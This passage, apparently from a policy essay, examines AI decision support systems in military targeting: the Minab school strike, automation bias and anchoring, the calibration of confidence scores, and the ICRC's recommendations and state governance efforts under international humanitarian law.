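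Minab is legally the reverse of the village case, because the school was a former military building. Just Security explains that the naval buildings on the same block were a lawful target, but under Article 52 the school building's former use did not make it one. Human Rights Watch considers the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions (*Iran*, 2026).

It is not established that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, ranked it or processed the old coordinates. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

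If CNN's sources are right, the software raised a valid alarm and people overrode it, much as on the Vincennes, so automation bias does not explain the ignored warnings. The case fits the argument about speed better, but commanders can also rush through a target list that people compiled by hand, and no public evidence shows that AI determined the pace that day.

### Whether speed protects civilians

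Supporters of AI DSS can instead argue that software that compared every target with recent satellite images and a register of schools might have flagged the building at Minab within seconds, and that people without such tools also make fatal mistakes under pressure. Stewart and Hinds accept part of this case, as the ICRC did in its paper on AI, and mention tools that could alert troops to civilians or recognize protective emblems.

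Supporters also argue that a force can save time on routine analysis and spend it watching the target before firing. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies targeting, because people need time at every stage, not only before the final decision. Their main example is the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The American commander said afterwards, "We did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". A pattern of life is a picture of who comes and goes around a place, and when. Observers can record it only as it happens. Older video of Kabul could not have replaced that observation, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved.

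Taking time also helps staff understand their own plan. A planner who receives a finished recommendation has not worked through the alternatives and may not notice what has changed since the system produced it. A slower attack leaves more time to issue warnings, choose another method or decide not to attack, and it gives civilians time to take shelter or leave.

Stewart and Hinds support this with cases and military doctrine but don't compare fast and slow strikes, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their argument is most convincing for planned attacks on buildings. It is weaker where troops are under fire, or where a quick alert that children have entered a building could stop a strike. Civilians may benefit if a force uses the hours it saves to watch the building, but an army that wants to outpace its enemy has a strong incentive to use them on more targets.

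Dorsey applies the problem to proportionality. Some armed forces use a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may not need higher-level approval. The law requires a fresh assessment for each attack, but officers given a fixed cutoff may treat any lower figure as acceptable. AI DSS can make this worse by producing estimates quickly and in large numbers.

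The system's first estimate may also influence the commander through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. Suppose a system predicts that a strike will kill four people, and a new photograph then shows a family arriving with relatives. A commander who starts from four may raise the estimate to six when the evidence supports twelve. A record of the decision would show that a human corrected the system, even though the estimate was still too low.

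Dorsey also expects a gradual loss of skill. Commanders who repeatedly follow recommendations get less practice in weighing harm against advantage, and may become less able to notice a bad recommendation or to work when the system fails. She cites research on automation bias and deskilling, but no experiment comparing commanders' proportionality assessments with and without an AI DSS. In her account, the reliance on numbers predates AI, so removing the software would not by itself restore the judgement she wants to protect.

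## The proposed limits and what has become of them

In their consultation report, Greipl, Davison and Hinds list measures that might reduce an AI DSS's errors or help officers catch them. They do not propose a general ban on such systems. Most of the measures are sensible, but all are harder to apply in war than in theory.

### Testing, documentation and updates

An armed force can start by restricting a system to conditions in which it has been tested. In the consultation report's example, a system that learned to recognize tanks from images taken on clear days may fail in other weather. A rule about weather is easy to write, but an army cannot list every other way a battlefield may differ from the test images, such as new camouflage or a column of refugees on tractors. A commander with no system tested for the present conditions will also be tempted to use an untested one.

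Test results go out of date as well. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warned that training data can quickly lose their value once a conflict begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. Armed forces therefore need to monitor systems in use and retest them. To monitor a targeting system, an army has to find out whether a building it struck held rockets and who the dead were, but often it cannot send anyone to look. If it instead classifies the dead using the data that put them on the target list, it will repeat its original mistakes.

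Online learning undermines retesting because the model in use may differ from the one that passed the test a week earlier. An army can avoid this by freezing the model, collecting new data, retraining it away from the battlefield and testing the result before release. But any trick the enemy has discovered will keep working until the new version arrives.

A model card is a short document in which developers record what data a model was trained on, how they tested it and where it performs badly. In the village case, the officer might learn from the card that the training data included very few ambulances. An enemy who obtained the card would learn of the same weakness and could exploit it. Secrecy reduces that risk, but it also keeps the card from allies and outside researchers who might spot a problem.

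Developers also need guidance on the law before they choose data and thresholds. An engineer cannot build "feasible precautions" into software from the treaty's words alone, so lawyers have to turn those words into testable requirements. This revives the dispute over how far the law can be expressed in numbers. The ICRC now discusses IHL directly with technology companies, including the danger to the companies themselves. The law initially protects a company's premises and staff as civilian, but if an army uses the company's servers, they can become a military objective under the same test that applies to the village school.

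### What a score of 95 per cent means

Many systems can attach a confidence score to an output. In the consultation report's example, a system gives a score of 95 per cent that someone is "in military uniform". Whether that person may lawfully be attacked depends on their status and conduct, not their clothing. They may be an army medic, whom the law protects, or a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. A low score does not show that someone is a civilian either, since a fighter in civilian clothes would score close to zero.

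The number is also easy to misread. The following example uses invented figures and is not from the consultation report. Suppose 10,000 people live in a district and 100 of them are fighters. A classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the fighters and 95 per cent of the civilians. It flags 95 fighters, but it also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 civilians, which is 495 people. Of the 590 people flagged, only 95, or about 16 per cent, are fighters.

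The 95 per cent in this calculation is an accuracy rate, which measures how often the classifier is right about people whose true status is already known. A confidence score is supposed to measure how likely a particular output is to be right. Engineers call such a score calibrated if it matches what happens in practice, so that of every hundred people a system labels as fighters with 95 per cent confidence, 95 really are fighters. If the classifier gives only a yes or a no, a calibrated score for anyone it flags in this district would be about 16 per cent.

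Good calibration in a test may not carry over to the field. If developers tried the same classifier on 5,000 fighters and 5,000 civilians, it would flag 4,750 fighters and 250 civilians. Since 95 per cent of the people flagged would be fighters, the developers could honestly attach a score of 95 per cent to each flag. The screen would then show the same score in the district, where the correct figure is 16 per cent. To correct the score, the army would need to know roughly how many fighters live there, which may be one of the things it hoped to learn from the system.

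### Training, narrower tasks and slower decisions

The ICRC wants every user to receive training on the specific system they will use, including how it generates outputs and how an enemy might deceive it, followed by exercises in realistic settings. The West Point results give this some support, although the experienced radiologists show that expertise is not enough. A large update can make recent training obsolete, and training does not help an officer whose orders allow only 20 seconds for each name.

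Limits on tasks and contexts are easier to enforce when software does only one thing. An army could allow a system to count lorries on a supply road but forbid its use for proposing people as targets. A language model accepts almost any question, so an officer who has one for summarizing reports can also ask it which house to strike. The army then has to rely on orders, technical restrictions and regular checks of what officers ask it.

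The consultation report also suggests deliberately slowing some decisions. The ICRC later adopted this idea as "tactical patience", a long-standing military practice of waiting at certain points to think or learn more. Commanders will resist if they expect the enemy to use the time. For planned strikes, though, closer scrutiny may require extra staff more than extra time, because several officers can examine different targets at once. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 21 officers could cover by each working one eight-hour shift. An army that did this would lose some of the staff savings that made the software attractive.

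### Legal review and the additions of August 2024

In August 2024, Zhou and Greipl put more weight on legal review, in which a state checks whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare complies with international law before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires such reviews. Zhou and Greipl called it critical that these reviews include any AI DSS that is built into a weapon system or forms part of how an army expects to use one. They asked states to consider reviewing all other AI DSS involved in decisions to use force, at least as a matter of policy.

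They want reviewers to consider the users and the pressure to decide quickly as well as the software, because the same program might be acceptable when officers have an hour for each target and unacceptable when they have half a minute. Reviews have limits, however. States rarely publish their reviews, and neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. A language model bought for office work could also reach a targeting staff without anyone having thought of it as a method of warfare.

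Zhou and Greipl proposed that users be able to cross-check an output against data from another source. This check won't catch a mistake that both sources share, as when the village bread van produced three matching alerts. An officer would need to know where each piece of information came from, and a simple map or list may not show that.

They urged particular caution with systems that predict how dangerous people are or recommend courses of action, and suggested that armed forces may need to restrict systems from continuing to learn while in use. The only complete exclusion they demanded was of AI DSS from nuclear command and control.

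They also asked armies to invest in systems designed specifically to protect civilians, which they found largely missing. One such system could map how power stations, pumps and hospitals depend on each other, so that engineers could warn a commander about the indirect effects of a strike. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, argues that AI DSS leave the rules on attacks unchanged but affect what decision-makers can foresee. If software has predicted that a strike will cut off a hospital's water, the commander can hardly call that harm unforeseeable. Such a tool could therefore make the law more demanding in practice, provided the army buys it and its predictions are reliable.

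### From expert proposals to ICRC recommendations

The ICRC soon adopted much of this as its position. Later in 2024 it published *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts*, which, unlike the consultation report, presents the ICRC's own legal views. It covers several subjects, including AI that informs decisions about whom or what to attack. The ICRC maintained that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful.

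In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, in Resolution 79/239, to seek views on military AI. The ICRC responded on 11 April 2025 and attached 16 "preliminary recommendations" on AI decision support systems, which range from the choice of data to reviews after an operation. Six contain the word "must", while most of the others set out what developers, users or states "should" do.

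The ICRC has made several of its demands firmer since August 2024. It had presented cross-checking as one possible way to help users question an output, but it now says that users must assess information from all sources reasonably available and must not base a legal assessment on an AI DSS alone. States must include AI DSS in legal reviews where the systems form part of a weapon or of the way an army uses it, and must update the review after any change that alters a system's function or effects. The ICRC also added a prohibition on AI DSS generating target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention. Another new recommendation is that detaining authorities should keep direct contact with detainees even if software helps to manage them.

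The insistence on human judgement and the exclusion from nuclear command are unchanged, but other points are somewhat weaker. None of the 16 recommendations repeats the special caution about predictions and recommended courses of action, and none mentions online learning by name. The ICRC does recommend that developers retest a system after any modification that alters its function or effects, which would be nearly impossible for a system that keeps modifying itself. Although speed is one of its main concerns, the ICRC says only that armed forces "should consider" how to maintain tactical patience.

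In a 2025 submission, the ICRC treated existing IHL as the starting point for AI DSS and said that states could add legal instruments, operational guidance or policies where necessary, depending on the use. It did not ask for a treaty on AI DSS, but repeated its call for binding rules on autonomous weapons. In an undated speech, *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation*, the ICRC likewise called for a treaty on autonomous weapons but a human-centred approach to military AI in general.

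This division was still in place in mid-2026. In June, the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI listed AI DSS as one of three applications that pose significant risks, together with AWS and AI in cyber operations. The fuller version online by July called for a binding treaty on AWS and, for DSS, referred readers to the 16 recommendations. On 8 October, the ICRC published a separate page, *Frequently asked questions* (2026), on the use of AI DSS in armed conflict.

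The ICRC's most prominent appeals that autumn concerned autonomous weapons. In October, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) called for rules on them, and on 18 November the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve human control over force. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, used broader language. In an ICRC statement (2026) on 12 November, she urged states not to let warfare be "handed over to machines". On 24 November she addressed the UN Security Council, and the ICRC (2026) headed her speech with the principle that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put hostilities beyond human control. That principle could cover AI DSS, since the ICRC regards systems that influence how armies use weapons as part of their methods of warfare, but it does not amount to a request for a treaty on them.

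A treaty limited to AWS would not cover a weapon whose targets a human formally approves. An army could therefore have an officer approve each of the software's targets within seconds and argue that the treaty did not apply. The ICRC's prohibition on feeding targets directly into anti-personnel weapons would not clearly cover this arrangement either, because the officer's approval would come between the software and the weapon.

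The campaign group Article 36, named after the Protocol's rule on legal review, wants states to go further. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. They want those rules to prevent such systems from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions, whereas the ICRC objects to an output being the sole basis. An officer who glances at one old photograph before approving a target might satisfy the ICRC's wording while relying almost entirely on the software.

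A halt would be clearer than a list of recommendations, and it would not depend on every officer resisting automation bias. But it could also stop armies from using tools that detect when a target has become a school. It would also be hard to verify, because outside observers can't tell from a strike whether a person or a program first suggested the target.

### What states have adopted

States have so far produced mainly general principles. In Resolution 79/239 they affirmed that international law applies to military AI but set no specific limits on decision support. Zhou and Greipl listed the other main documents up to August 2024, including a US-led political declaration on responsible military use, China's Global AI Governance Initiative, NATO's AI strategy and national policies from France, Britain and Japan. States have also discussed the subject at the summits on Responsible AI in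 the Military Domain, which began in The Hague in 2023. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Paoli, 2025) describes such initiatives as "mushrooming".

AI decision support has at least come up at the Security Council. The introduction to the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on Artificial intelligence* lists AI-enabled decision-support systems among the technologies that made the September 2025 discussion urgent. According to the United Nations transcript, Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions. When the Council discussed new technology again in November 2026, India called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). Few governments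 would object to oversight in principle, but it is harder to settle how long an officer needs for each target and what the officer must be able to see.

Autonomous weapons have had their own forum for more than a decade, in expert meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The ICRC called the treaty's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, a "critical opportunity" for states to launch negotiations on a binding instrument, which would regulate autonomous weapons but not DSS. The emphasis was the same at the Security Council a few days after the ICRC's statement. UN News, in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), reported that AI was "already assisting in targeting", while Guterres demanded a future without "killer robots".

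### Whether armies can govern military AI responsibly

A more basic objection is that no set of safeguards can keep up with war. According to the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The impossibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024), drone systems need updates every six to 12 weeks to stay effective, and more complex AI systems probably need them more often. Each substantial update may break something that worked before, so the army has to recheck the system, and armies at war are reluctant to spend time on that. For example, if a version stays effective for six weeks and a proper check takes four, the army can use it for only two weeks.

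Faster testing would help somewhat. Developers could keep a large collection of difficult cases, such as ambulances and schools near barracks, and run every new version on it overnight. This would show whether an update had damaged an existing ability, but not how the system handles a new enemy trick or how tired officers respond to its outputs.

The best reply is that a responsible army can decide not to use a system. The ICRC wants users to ask whether they should use an AI DSS at all before they ask how, and to restrict it to tasks and contexts for which it has been rigorously tested and reviewed. If a review after an operation finds a problem with reliability, compliance or safety, the army should be able to suspend the system until developers have fixed and retested it. On this view, if updates come too fast for proper checks, the army has a reason not to use the system for targeting,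 and it can still fight with slower methods. The objection then shows that responsible use may be rare, but not that it is impossible.

The blog post already covers part of this reply by calling for procedures that allow an army to do without an untested system. Whether armies would follow those procedures while an enemy was using similar software remains in dispute. Geairon thinks the protection of civilian infrastructure depends less on technical performance than on legal discipline, transparency and human judgement, and wartime pressure weakens all three. Air forces do sometimes ground an aircraft type they need after an unexplained crash. But a wrong name on a target list is harder to notice than a crash, and an army may never learn of the error.
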